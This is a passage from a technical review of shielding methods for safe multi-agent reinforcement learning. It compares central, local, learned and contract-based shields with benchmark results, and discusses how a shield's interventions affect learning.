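
Splitting a central shield into local ones rules out some safe joint actions, as in the doorway example. Adalat and colleagues add rewards to this problem. In their example, two agents each choose 0 (wait) or 1 (enter). Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team gets the highest reward from (1, 0), where only agent 1 enters.

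To put numbers on it, suppose the team earns 10 for (1, 0), 6 for (0, 1) and 1 for (0, 0). A central shield allows all three, so the agents can learn to earn 10. These are the options with local shields:

| Agent 1's mask | Agent 2's mask | Joint actions allowed | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 10 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 6 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | All four, including (1, 1) | Unsafe |

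If local shields must be safe whatever the teammate does, only the first row remains. If the agents agree in advance that agent 2 always plays 0, the team can earn 10 but loses the safe joint action (0, 1). The opposite agreement loses the best joint action.

### Independent masks and the Cartesian product

When agents choose independently, any action in one agent's mask can occur with any action in another's. The allowed joint actions therefore form a Cartesian product, M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ, where Mᵢ is agent i's mask. For two agents, this is a rectangle in a table with one agent's actions as rows and the other's as columns. The three safe joint actions at the doorway form an L, so masks that exclude every unsafe joint action can allow at most two of the three.

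How much a product can keep depends on the rule. With ten agents that can each enter or wait, the counts for a single step are:

| Rule | Safe joint actions | Most that independent masks can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Not all ten may enter | 1,023 | 512 |
| At most one may enter | 11 | 2 |
| An even number must enter | 512 | 1 |

Making one agent wait satisfies the first rule, but the second requires nine to wait. The even-number rule, an example from *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leaves no agent any choice, because changing one agent's action always makes an even number odd.

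A set of local shields that are safe against anything the teammates do may not exist. None exists for the chosen specification in three of the six benchmarks that Adalat and colleagues used. In one of these, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The specification requires the runner to always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Since a teammate could step off a plate at any time, the runner's shield can't assume that a door will stay open. The researchers had to give the runner a substitute rule that kept it out of the doors and the area beyond them.

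Another example is a warehouse task in which an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot gets out of the way in time depends on both robots' moves in the same step, so its mask can leave it no allowed action. Adalat and colleagues address this by letting agents rely on certified promises from one another.

### Growing the masks from one safe joint action

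The algorithm in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes a finished central shield and splits it into local shields that need no communication. For each state of the central shield and each observation possible there, it does the following:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield allows, and give each agent a mask containing only its own part of it.
2. Take one agent and one action that is not yet in its mask.
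3. List every joint action that would become possible if the mask included this action, given the other agents' current masks.
4. Add the action if all of these joint actions are safe, and reject it otherwise.
5. Repeat until every action of every agent has had its turn.

In the five-cell corridor, with robot A in cell 2 and robot B in cell 3, the central shield allows six of the nine joint actions. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm goes through these steps:

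| Action considered | New joint actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A moves left | (left, stay) | Added |
| A moves right | (right, stay) | Rejected, collision |
| B moves left | (stay, left), (left, left) | Rejected, the first is a collision |
| B moves right | (stay, right), (left, right) | Added |

Robot A may now stay or move left, and robot B may stay or move right. This keeps four of the six safe joint actions and loses (left, left) and (right, right), in which one robot follows the other. Following is safe only if both robots move in the same step, and neither local shield can ensure that.

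The result depends on the starting point and the order of the agents. If the algorithm starts from (left, right) and considers robot A first, robot A gets all three actions and robot B may only move right. If it considers robot B first, robot B gets all three and robot A may only move left. Either way, the masks keep three joint actions instead of four, and the algorithm can't enlarge them further. The agent considered first gets priority, and the other may only take actions that are safe whatever the first one does. The paper suggests randomizing the order, which would spread the priority among the agents.

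None of these choices depends on reward. In the 2×2 example, the algorithm could just as easily give agent 2 right of way. The team could then never earn more than 6, however long it trained, because the shield would block the action that earns 10. According to the paper, these arbitrary choices don't affect safety but could affect performance.

The algorithm must also ensure that each local shield can track its own state. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and they can see the flow through every valve but not whether another agent's valve is open. If an open valve sometimes lets no water through, an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether that valve is open. Its shield then can't track a rule about how long each valve must stay open. The algorithm therefore also rejects an action if, after adding it, the next observation would no longer determine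 the shield's next state.

The paper proves that the local shields enforce every rule the central shield enforces, as long as every action is available in every state of the environment. They always allow at least one joint action. If the central shield's safe sets are products and its memory is easy to track, the local shields are as permissive as possible. Splitting the central shield takes time proportional to the number of its state-observation pairs. But the method requires computing the central shield first, so it removes the need to communicate without reducing the extra computation that comes with adding agents. Factored shields do reduce that computation.

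### How much the split cost in tests

In the tests, two agents had to swap positions on the four grid maps from the 2021 experiments with factored shields. One central shield covered all four maps because it used only the agents' relative positions. Computing it took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

Averaged over the shield's states, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the local shields allowed 22.07, or 95 per cent as many. The loss looks small because the average includes many states where the agents are too far apart to collide. The average number of blocked joint actions rose from 1.70 to 2.93, or by 72 per cent. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the average number of allowed joint actions fell from 21.67 to 20.81.

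On the grid maps, independent Q-learners trained for 2.5 million steps, with ten runs per setting. The table shows average test returns ± standard errors, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets. Neither kind of shield allowed any violations.

| Map and start | Central shield | Local shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 (12.3) |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 (0) |
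| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 (4.8) |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 (0) |
| ISR, random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
| MIT, random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 ± 0.4 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| SUNY, random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |

The paper concludes that neither the central shield nor the local shields consistently did better. That is roughly right, though agents with local shields earned less reward in six of the eight settings and averaged about 2.5 points less across all eight. The losses on Pentagon and SUNY with random starts are more than twice their standard errors, but so is the gain on SUNY with fixed starts.

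In the momentum task, two particles had to change places without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart in either direction. When the agents observed both positions and velocities, they earned the same reward with local shields as with a central one. When they observed only relative positions, they surprisingly earned more with local shields, averaging 82.8 from fixed starts and 80.5 from random ones, compared with about 71 in both cases with the central shield.

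Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest why a less permissive shield might not do worse. A local shield always gives the same mask for the same observation. A central shield may allow an action at one time and block it at another because of something the agent can't see, which makes the environment look less stable to an independent learner. This explanation is plausible, but the local shields' advantage disappeared when they repeated the task from random starts with 50 runs per method. The discounted reward was 26.0 ± 3.2 with the local shields from the 2022 method and 29.7 ± 3.8 with the central shield.

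### Agents that see different things

In all the tests so far, both agents received the same safety-relevant information. Real robots usually have their own sensors, and an agent may receive the same observation in several states that call for different actions. Its mask must then be safe in all of them:

Maskᵢ(o) = the actions that belong to Aᵢ(s) for every state s in which agent i could observe o,

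where Aᵢ(s) is the mask the designer would give agent i if it could recognize state s. If the sets Aᵢ(s) have no action in common, the mask is empty and the shield fails.

Whether this problem arises can depend on which agent must adapt to the other. Melcer and colleagues describe two agents with two actions, a₀ and a₁. In state s₀ they must choose the same action, and in state s₁ they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 1 always plays a₀, agent 2 must play a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it can't do without knowing the state. If agent 2 always plays a₀ instead, agent 1 can choose the correct action in each state.

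With two options in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one. The 2024 method hands the choice to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It lists, for each state, every set of masks that is safe and can't grow any further. The doorway has two such sets and the corridor position has three. The formula then contains three conditions:

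- The solver picks exactly one set of masks for each state.
- If the chosen set excludes an action for some agent, that agent's mask also excludes it for every observation possible in that state.
- Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

Any solution gives each agent a safe local shield that requires no communication. The solver accepts any solution that works, even if another would allow more actions or earn more reward. If it finds none, a shield may still exist, because the general problem is undecidable and any method that always finishes must sometimes miss one. The safety guarantee holds only if every agent follows its shield, because each shield relies on the others.

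All the tests again had two agents. In the easier test, agents on the four grid maps could see each other only within two units. A simpler method that picks any set of masks for each state was enough, because agents further apart than that can't collide in one step. Agents earned 61.1 with the simpler method and 45.0 with the SAT method, compared with 61.8 with a central shield and 5.6 with no shield. The unshielded agents had 113 violations per 100 episodes. Melcer and colleagues attribute differences between the two splitting methods to chance, which is possible given the standard errors of 5.7 and 7.3.

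### What memory buys and what it costs

A harder test, Flashlight, shows how much an agent can gain from remembering its last observation. Each agent must move at every step and sees only adjacent squares. It can switch on a light that lets both agents see each other up to five units away for one step, but the light then has to recharge. Only the SAT method could split the shield in this task. The table shows discounted rewards over ten runs, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets.

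| Grid | Recharge steps | Local, no memory | Local, one step of memory | Central | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6×6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 6×6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6×6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10×10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10×10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

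Without memory, an agent's shield has to become cautious as soon as the light goes out. With one step of memory, it can take into account that the other agent can't have gone far. This helps in every row, but on the small grid the local shields still earn 10 points less than the central shield when the light recharges quickly, and 47 points less when it recharges slowly. These losses are far larger than on the maps where both agents saw everything, so missing information reduces reward more here than the Cartesian limit did there.

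On the large grid, the local shields with memory beat both the central shield and no shield. However, the results for those two alternatives have standard errors between 11 and 20, so some of their agents probably failed to learn the task at all.

Memory makes the shield harder to compute because the solver has to choose a mask for each sequence of observations instead of each single observation. With 100 possible observations, one step of memory produces up to 10,000 sequences and two steps produce up to a million, though many of these can't occur. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024), a project poster, also lists longer synthesis time as a drawback of bounded history.

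### Writing a joint plan by hand

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process is the standard model of a team in which each agent has its own incomplete view. A short memory of observations is useless to an agent that sees the same thing at every step. For this case, *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) lets the designer write a plan that the local shields follow step by step.

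The designer's plan lists which states are safe to enter at each step, and can include loops and choices that depend on the current state. Software turns the plan into a global shield, then splits that into one small machine per agent. Each machine tracks the situations the team could be in, given what its agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Where the safe joint actions don't form a product of individual action sets, the software picks the largest subset that does. In the corridor position, that would be the set of four.

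In the paper's example, two blind agents must reach their targets without meeting. No shield based only on the current observation can help, because the observation never changes. A three-step plan solves the problem, since each machine can count the steps. The PRISM model checker confirmed that, whatever the agents' policies, they could not reach an unsafe state and the shield would always allow at least one action. But each step of the plan permits only one state, so the designer has in effect written the agents' whole route.

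Yang and Yoshida also tested two more general plans on random grids. The cautious plan requires only that the agents stay in safe states forever. The flexible plan has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The table shows results for agents that chose at random among their permitted actions on 4×4 grids with nine obstacles, which leave only seven free cells.

| Agents | Sight radius | Shield | Collided | Shield ran out of actions | All reached targets |
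|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Flexible | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | Flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | Flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, but the flexible one often had no action left to allow when the agents saw too little. A real robot would then need a fallback. The cautious shield avoids this mostly by making agents stay where they are. The flexible shield worked well for two agents that could see one cell around them, but it failed in two runs out of five when a third agent was added.

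The definition of a collision is also lenient, because it covers two agents in the same cell but not two agents that swap cells, which the corridor example forbids. When an agent's machine can't determine whether the plan has already failed, it proceeds as if the plan hasn't. The designer therefore has to check each plan with PRISM, as in the blind example, before relying on it.

### Learning the masks without a model

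Writing a model of the environment is error-prone, and the 2022 paper reports that several early versions of its model contained subtle but serious bugs. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) instead trains neural networks to produce the masks from experience, without a model or written specification. The environment only signals when a joint action has caused a violation.

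Each agent's network gives each of its actions a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the mask contains every action with a score above 0.5. Dividing by the agent's highest score ensures that at least one action always scores 1. To train these networks, the method combines them into a score for the joint action:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min over agents of Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ).

Training pushes F towards 1 for joint actions that were safe and towards 0.01 for those that caused a violation. F is never lower than the smallest individual score. So if F is close to 0 for a collision, at least one agent's score for its own action is also close to 0, and that agent's mask blocks the action.

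The extra network D is there because of the Cartesian limit. At the doorway, the masks might let agent 1 enter or wait but require agent 2 to wait. The lowest individual score for (wait, enter) is then 0, even though that joint action is safe. D can supply the missing 1, so the safe example doesn't push agent 2's score for entering back up. The agents don't use D when they act, so the joint action stays blocked.

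The masks are safe if the networks learn F perfectly, but nothing guarantees that they will, and agents have to cause violations before the networks can learn to prevent them. The masks also keep changing during training, which adds non-stationarity that fixed shields avoid. At one point, a policy's most likely action was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. When a shield later blocks such an action, the sudden change can cause numerical errors, so Melcer and colleagues limited how much more likely the policy could make one action than another.

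Tests of the method covered one grid map and two small kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with ten runs each. Unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in all three. In the kitchens, agents with learned shields earned nearly as much reward as unshielded agents, which kept colliding late into training. Agents with a large collision penalty failed to learn a useful policy in the kitchens.

The method requires every agent to observe the full state, and every state to have at least one safe joint action. The second condition fails if a car is moving too fast to stop. Melcer and colleagues propose a separate network to predict such states. They are not confident that adding memory to the networks would be enough to make the method sound for agents that see only part of the state.

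## Can certified promises between agents recover the lost teamwork?

A local shield that assumes nothing about the other agents has to be safe against everything they might do. Assume-guarantee reasoning relaxes this by letting one agent's shield assume that the other agents keep certain promises, provided the designer proves beforehand that their own shields will enforce those promises. At the doorway, if robot 2's shield never lets robot 2 enter, robot 1's shield can leave robot 1 free to enter or wait. The robots don't need to communicate, because the designer settles both shields in advance.

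The proof must not be circular. Suppose each robot promises only that there will be no collision. If robot 1's shield assumes that robot 2 keeps this promise, the assumption excludes the case where both enter, so entering looks safe. The same reasoning makes entering look safe for robot 2, so both enter and collide.

Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order so that they don't rely on each other in a circle. Adalat and colleagues allow mutual reliance and check all the promises in a single calculation.

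### Promises in a fixed order

In Brorholt and colleagues' method, each agent's shield may rely on the promises of lower-numbered agents, so agent 1's shield relies on none. To build each shield, the software removes from the model all behaviour that would break those promises, reduces the model to what that agent can observe, and solves a safety game on the result. An observation counts as safe only if every state that could produce it is safe.

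The larger example is a simulated chemical plant with ten storage units and two consumers. Each unit controls three inlet valves and observes only its own volume and a clock. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run dry. Unit 9 can't guarantee on its own that it won't run dry, because two outgoing flows can drain at least 4.3 litres per second from it, while its one outside supplier delivers at most 3.15. It also has to draw on other units, which might be empty.

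The researchers therefore made every unit promise never to run dry, although the specification requires this only of units 9 and 10. Units 1 to 3 can keep the promise on their own by buying from outside suppliers. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and the chain continues down to units 9 and 10. Computing the shields took less than a second. A central shield was infeasible because the plant has more than a billion joint actions.

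The researchers chose these promises by hand and call finding them "an art". The fixed order also excludes some arrangements. If unit 1 depended on a pipe from unit 9, each would need the other's promise, and no order would work.

### Training one agent at a time

The promises also help with non-stationarity. Once a unit's suppliers can't run dry, their behavior no longer affects what the unit observes, which depends only on how much its customers take. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the units from the consumers backwards, from unit 10 to unit 1. While one unit trains, those already trained follow their finished policies and the rest act at random within their shields.

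The paper proves that each unit's observations during training follow the same distribution as they will in the finished system. Each learner therefore faces a fixed environment. The method works only if the dependencies contain no cycle, so it can't train two robots that react to each other.

Each agent also minimises its own cost rather than the team's. If every agent finds a unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal: no agent can do better without another doing worse. This is a weak standard for a team, because a result can meet it even when one agent could cut another's cost by 100 by adding 1 to its own.

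The experiments compared this method with a central policy that chose all the agents' actions and with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the agents share a centralised critic during training. The MAPPO agents had no shield and received a penalty for unsafe states. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the lowest reported costs, except for the central policy in the car platoon, for which the paper gives only a comparison with random actions.

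| Task | One agent at a time, shielded | Central policy, shielded | MAPPO, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-car platoon | 26,435 | Slightly better than random actions (71,871) | 16,854 |
| Chemical plant | 172 | 292 | 291 |

Training agents separately clearly helped. Between the two shielded methods, which used the same learning algorithm, separate training cut the best cost in the plant by 41 per cent. The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because the algorithm, the training order and the shield all differ. MAPPO's best platoon policy beat the shielded agents by driving very close to the car ahead, at the risk of a crash. Most MAPPO runs did much worse, often with costs above 100,000, largely because of the penalties.

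### Certifying all the promises together

Agents can safely rely on one another if each relies only on what the others have done so far. Suppose two tanks supply each other, and each can avoid running dry in the next second as long as the other contains water now. If both start with water, neither ever runs dry, although neither could guarantee this alone. The proof moves forward one second at a time, so it isn't circular.

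Adalat and colleagues apply this idea to contracts. Each agent in a contract promises to satisfy a formula in safety LTL. Together, the promises must imply the shared specification, and the agents must be able to keep all of them from the start.

For the second test, the software combines the state of the environment with one automaton per promise. W₀ contains every combined state x in which no promise is broken. The software then repeats this step until nothing changes:

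Wₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Wₖ : there are non-empty masks M₁, …, Mₙ such that Post(x, a) ⊆ Wₖ for every joint action a in M₁ × … × Mₙ }.

Solving an ordinary safety game requires finding one action that keeps play inside the set. Here the software searches for a combination of masks, one per agent, that keeps play inside the set whichever permitted actions the agents choose. If the initial state is in the final set W, the contract passes. Each agent then receives its own mask for each state from the combination found for that state. Any joint action these masks allow leads back into W, so by induction the agents never break their promises.

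A mask may contain a single action, so a state passes the test whenever at least one joint action keeps the team inside Wₖ. W is therefore the same set a central shield would have for the same promises. Splitting the shield into independent masks gives the agents less choice but never causes a contract to fail.

Contracts can enforce specifications for which no ordinary per-agent shield exists, because a contract mask has to be safe only against the actions that the teammates' masks allow. In RWARE, a warehouse task where robots carry shelves, the search kept no contract with promises stricter than the specification itself. It was enough to require every robot to follow the shared rule and to let each robot rely on the others doing so.

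### The contract for Pressure Plate

In Pressure Plate, two holders keep doors open for a runner by standing on plates, on a grid of 7×4 cells. Written as a formula, the rule that the runner must always have a way back is

G((not at the goal ∧ (in door k ∨ past door k)) → can get back to before door k)

for each door k. The contract contains these promises:

| Agent | Promise |
|---|---|
| Holder 0 | Never abandon plate 0 before the goal is reached |
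| Holder 1 | Never abandon plate 1 before the goal is reached |
| Runner | Keep the specification above |

Suppose holder 0 is standing on its plate and the runner is about to enter the door. Under the contract, the holder's mask excludes stepping off, so the door will stay open behind the runner. The runner's mask can therefore include entering. The ordinary shield kept the runner out of the doors, so the runner never reached the goal.

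The contract is stricter than it needs to be. It forbids a holder from leaving its plate while the runner is still outside, which the specification would allow. It also makes the runner's safety depend on the holders. If a holder breaks down and rolls off its plate, the runner can be trapped, which couldn't happen under the ordinary shield.

### Choosing a contract by team reward

Melcer and colleagues' first splitting algorithm also computes safe local masks together, but it ignores reward when deciding which agent gives way. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training, then use the team's reward to choose among them.

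They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the software records their average return. After trying every contract once, it chooses the contract C with the highest value of

μ_C + β √( log(1 + N) / N_C ).

Here μ_C is the average return under the contract, N_C is the number of blocks that have used it, and N is the total number of blocks, counted as at least 1. The second term favours contracts that the team hasn't tried recently, and β sets its weight. All counts and returns shrink by 5 per cent after each block, because the agents keep learning and old results go out of date.

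The choice of contract can't make the agents unsafe, because every contract in the library is certified and the software switches contracts only between episodes. The agents have to agree on the current contract at each switch, but they don't need to communicate while acting.

As printed, though, the rule suits only small libraries. One of the benchmarks has 337 certified contracts, and by the time the software has tried them all, the count for the first one has shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With β = 1, as in that benchmark, the second term is then about 9,600, while a train can earn at most about 17 points per episode. The software would keep cycling through the contracts, always picking the one it had used least recently, almost regardless of reward.

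### Why a stricter contract can earn more

A more permissive shield allows more actions, but the extra actions may be poor. Adalat and colleagues therefore select contracts by reward, not by the number of actions they allow. These two criteria can differ greatly, as in another of their benchmarks, Level-Based Foraging. Two agents on a 5×5 grid have to collect one item that is too heavy for either alone. The specification forbids failed attempts, so an agent may try to load the item only when its partner loads at the same step.

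Suppose both agents are standing next to the item. Each has six actions: load, stay, or move in one of four directions. If agent 1's mask includes loading, agent 2's mask can't include anything else, and the reverse is also true. That leaves two kinds of safe masks:

| Masks | Joint actions allowed | Can the team collect the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents must load | 1 | Yes |
| Neither agent may load | Up to 25 | No |

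When several combinations of masks are safe, the paper's rule picks the one that allows the most actions in total. Under a contract that repeats only the specification, this rule would let the agents do anything except load, so they would earn nothing. A stricter contract whose promises rule out waiting beside the item would force both agents to load and collect the full reward. These outcomes are deduced from the published rules rather than measured separately, but they fit the paper's remark that the foraging library contains safe contracts with low rewards.

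A stricter contract can also help when the looser one already allows the best joint action. If the holders in Pressure Plate could step off whenever the runner was outside, the doors would keep opening and closing while the holders experimented, and the runner would find it hard to learn that walking to a door is worthwhile. Under the stricter contract, the door stays open once a holder is on its plate, so the runner has a steadier environment to learn from. The contract removes some safe behaviour, so it can't raise the best available reward, but independent learners often fall well short of that reward.

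### What the optimality theorem requires

The paper proves that if some contract in the library allows the team's best safe policy, then the best reward available under the library equals the best safe reward overall. The proof is short. Certified contracts allow only safe policies, so no policy they allow can earn more than the best safe one, and by assumption some contract allows that best policy. The theorem is correct, but nearly all the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

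Like other temporal-logic shields, contracts are only as reliable as their model. The model must be finite, include every possible next state that matters to the promises, and correctly record whether each relevant proposition holds. Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract. The paper proves its result for tasks where agents observe the full state, so the result doesn't solve the problem of limited sight seen in the Flashlight experiments.

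The hardest condition to meet is that the library contains a suitable contract. Adalat and colleagues note that one exists if the promises can single out the optimal action for every agent in every reachable state, for instance by recording the last action as part of the state. But such a contract is the whole optimal plan written as rules, and the search is not directed toward finding it. The software generates candidates in a fixed order, without using reward, and tries promises about what must always hold before promises about the next step.

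The experiments also limited candidate promises to a formula depth of 2, where a basic proposition counts as 1. This allows "always p" but not a long conditional rule, so the researchers put the conditions inside the propositions. In RWARE, a single proposition covers the whole rule about not blocking a loaded robot. Promising that it always holds takes only one operator, but someone had to recognize beforehand that giving way was the behaviour that mattered.

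Even if the library contains the right contract, the bandit may not settle on it, and the agents may not learn the best policy the contract allows. The paper states that its safety theorem does not guarantee that the bandit converges.

Promises in safety LTL either hold or fail, so they can't express that a shorter delay is better. *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) proposes contracts that capture how agents must coordinate to get the best value of a specification, whatever the external environment does. Its method is for designing and verifying systems. Adalat and colleagues leave quantitative and probabilistic promises for future work.

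### Results on six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithms: eight without shields, five with ordinary or central shields, and two with contracts. The contract methods used independent PPO and independent Q-learning. Each setting had three runs of one million steps. This table shows the results of the contract search:

| Benchmark | Task | Candidates considered | Certified | Stricter than the specification | Ordinary per-agent shield possible? |
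|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Two cars follow a leader | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | Yes |
| Connector | Two agents draw paths on a 5×5 grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | No |
| Flatland | Two trains meet on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | Two agents lift one item | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | Two holders and a runner | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| RWARE | Two warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | No |

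In the Connector task, one cell is reserved for agent 0's path. Agent 0 can't stop agent 1 from entering that cell, so a shield for agent 0 alone can't keep the route clear. A contract can make agent 1 promise to stay out of it.

Four of the six searches stopped at a preset limit of about 4,100 or 12,000 candidates, so they may have missed better contracts. In Pressure Plate, the search could test only one candidate beyond the starting one, so it did almost nothing to find the contract for the doors.

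The paper presents rewards as learning curves and gives no table of final values. Where an ordinary per-agent shield was available, the contract methods got higher rewards than agents using it and approached the reward of a shielded PPO agent that controlled the whole team centrally. The comparison with the central agent is the most favourable evidence in the paper, because a central controller can choose from all safe joint actions. The margin over ordinary shields is less informative. If the software followed the published rules, agents with ordinary shields could never load the item in Level-Based Foraging, because neither shield could guarantee that the partner would load too, and the runner in Pressure Plate likewise couldn't enter the doors. Connector and RWARE had no ordinary per-agent shield to compare with.

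Contracts added little to training time. Independent PPO took 0 to 10 per cent longer to train with contracts than without a shield, or at most about four extra minutes on runs of roughly an hour. These figures exclude the time needed to build the library.

All the tasks had two or three learning agents. The platoon had three cars and a maximum gap of 20 units, far smaller than the ten-car platoon that Brorholt and colleagues shielded. Ten cars would be much harder to certify with contracts, because the software has to check the team's joint states.

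The experiments also don't make clear how much the bandit contributed. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so the bandit had nothing to choose between. In foraging, 390 contracts passed certification, but the paper calls the library small, so the software may have offered the bandit only a handful of them. In the other five tasks, none of the 15 algorithms trained under one fixed contract throughout. That comparison would separate the value of the promises from the value of choosing among them.

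## Does a shield make learning faster or slower?

Contracts added little to the time needed to run a fixed number of training steps, but a shield can also change how many steps the agents need. In the single-agent tests below, shielded agents usually did better early in training, but their final performance depended heavily on what the learning algorithm recorded when the shield changed an action.

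### How a shield saves or wastes experience

The largest saving comes from preventing early failures that end an episode. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away, and at each step an untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake. It survives all 20 steps in only 12 per cent of episodes. If a shield blocks the fatal actions, every episode lasts long enough to reach the goal, so the agent gets about eight times as many chances to find it. (Centipede, a game that ends as soon as either player stops, poses a similar problem.)

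A shield also leaves the agent fewer actions to compare. This speeds up learning unless one of the blocked actions leads to the highest reward, as it did for the drone that had to fly around the buildings. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that unshielded agents may learn more about how the environment works, because they try unsafe actions and observe the results.

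They compare masking with two ways of correcting an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement swaps the action for a random safe one or one chosen by a backup controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, which makes most sense for continuous actions such as a steering angle.

The methods differ in how much computation they add to each step. Masking usually requires checking every action, so a joint mask for three agents with five actions each would need 125 checks. Replacement with a backup controller needs only one check, on the action the agent chose. Projection must solve an optimisation problem whenever the chosen action is unsafe.

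The ways of replacing an unsafe action also affect exploration differently. Projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside it. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often led to a smaller safe set at the next step, so a few unsafe choices in a row could leave the agent with almost no safe actions to choose from. Random replacement picks evenly among the safe actions, while a backup controller keeps repeating its own actions.

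### What to learn from a replaced action

Return to the drone that proposes north when the shield makes it fly west. If it then earns 5, the learning algorithm can record this in four ways:

| Method | What the algorithm records |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | North earned 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | North earned 5 minus a penalty |
| Executed action | West earned 5 |
| Both | North earned 5 minus a penalty, and west earned 5 |

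The first record is accurate as long as the shield stays in place, because proposing north does lead to that reward, but it gives the drone no reason to stop proposing north. The third record, which the overview article on shields recommends, teaches the drone about west but nothing about north.

Random replacement discourages unsafe proposals even without a penalty. Suppose the safe actions in some state earn 1, 4 and 10, and later rewards don't matter. An unsafe proposal then earns 5 on average, so the agent does better by proposing the best safe action itself. With projection, the closest safe action may be the one that earns 10, and then the agent loses no reward by making an unsafe proposal. This may explain why random replacement intervened less often than projection in most of the tests below.

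Recording the executed action causes problems for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. Suppose the drone's policy picks north 90 per cent of the time and west 10 per cent, and the shield changes every north to west, so every recorded action is west. If the reward is 1 lower than the critic expected, a basic policy-gradient update lowers the score for west by 0.9 and raises the score for north by 0.9, before scaling by the learning rate. The drone then proposes north more often, and the shield has to intervene more. If the proposed actions were recorded instead, the effects of such critic errors on the policy updates would cancel out on average.

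Another option is to account for the shield when calculating the gradient, as probabilistic logic policy gradient does. Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) as arguing that policy-gradient methods need this correction to learn stably with projection, but that Q-learning needs no change if it records the proposed action.

### Why off-policy learners can misjudge blocked actions

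An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose, so it can use records of executed actions. However, Chatterji and Acar note that such algorithms converge only if the exploration policy and the learned policy cover the same states and actions. A hard shield breaks this condition if the algorithm evaluates every action but receives data only about the permitted ones.

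Suppose every Q-value starts at 20. In one state, the best permitted action is worth 8, and a blocked action would hit a wall and give a reward of -30. The agent soon learns the value of 8, but it never tries the blocked action, so that estimate stays at 20. The usual Q-learning update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, which is 20, and passes the error back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, it adds 18 to the value of the previous action when it should add 7.2.

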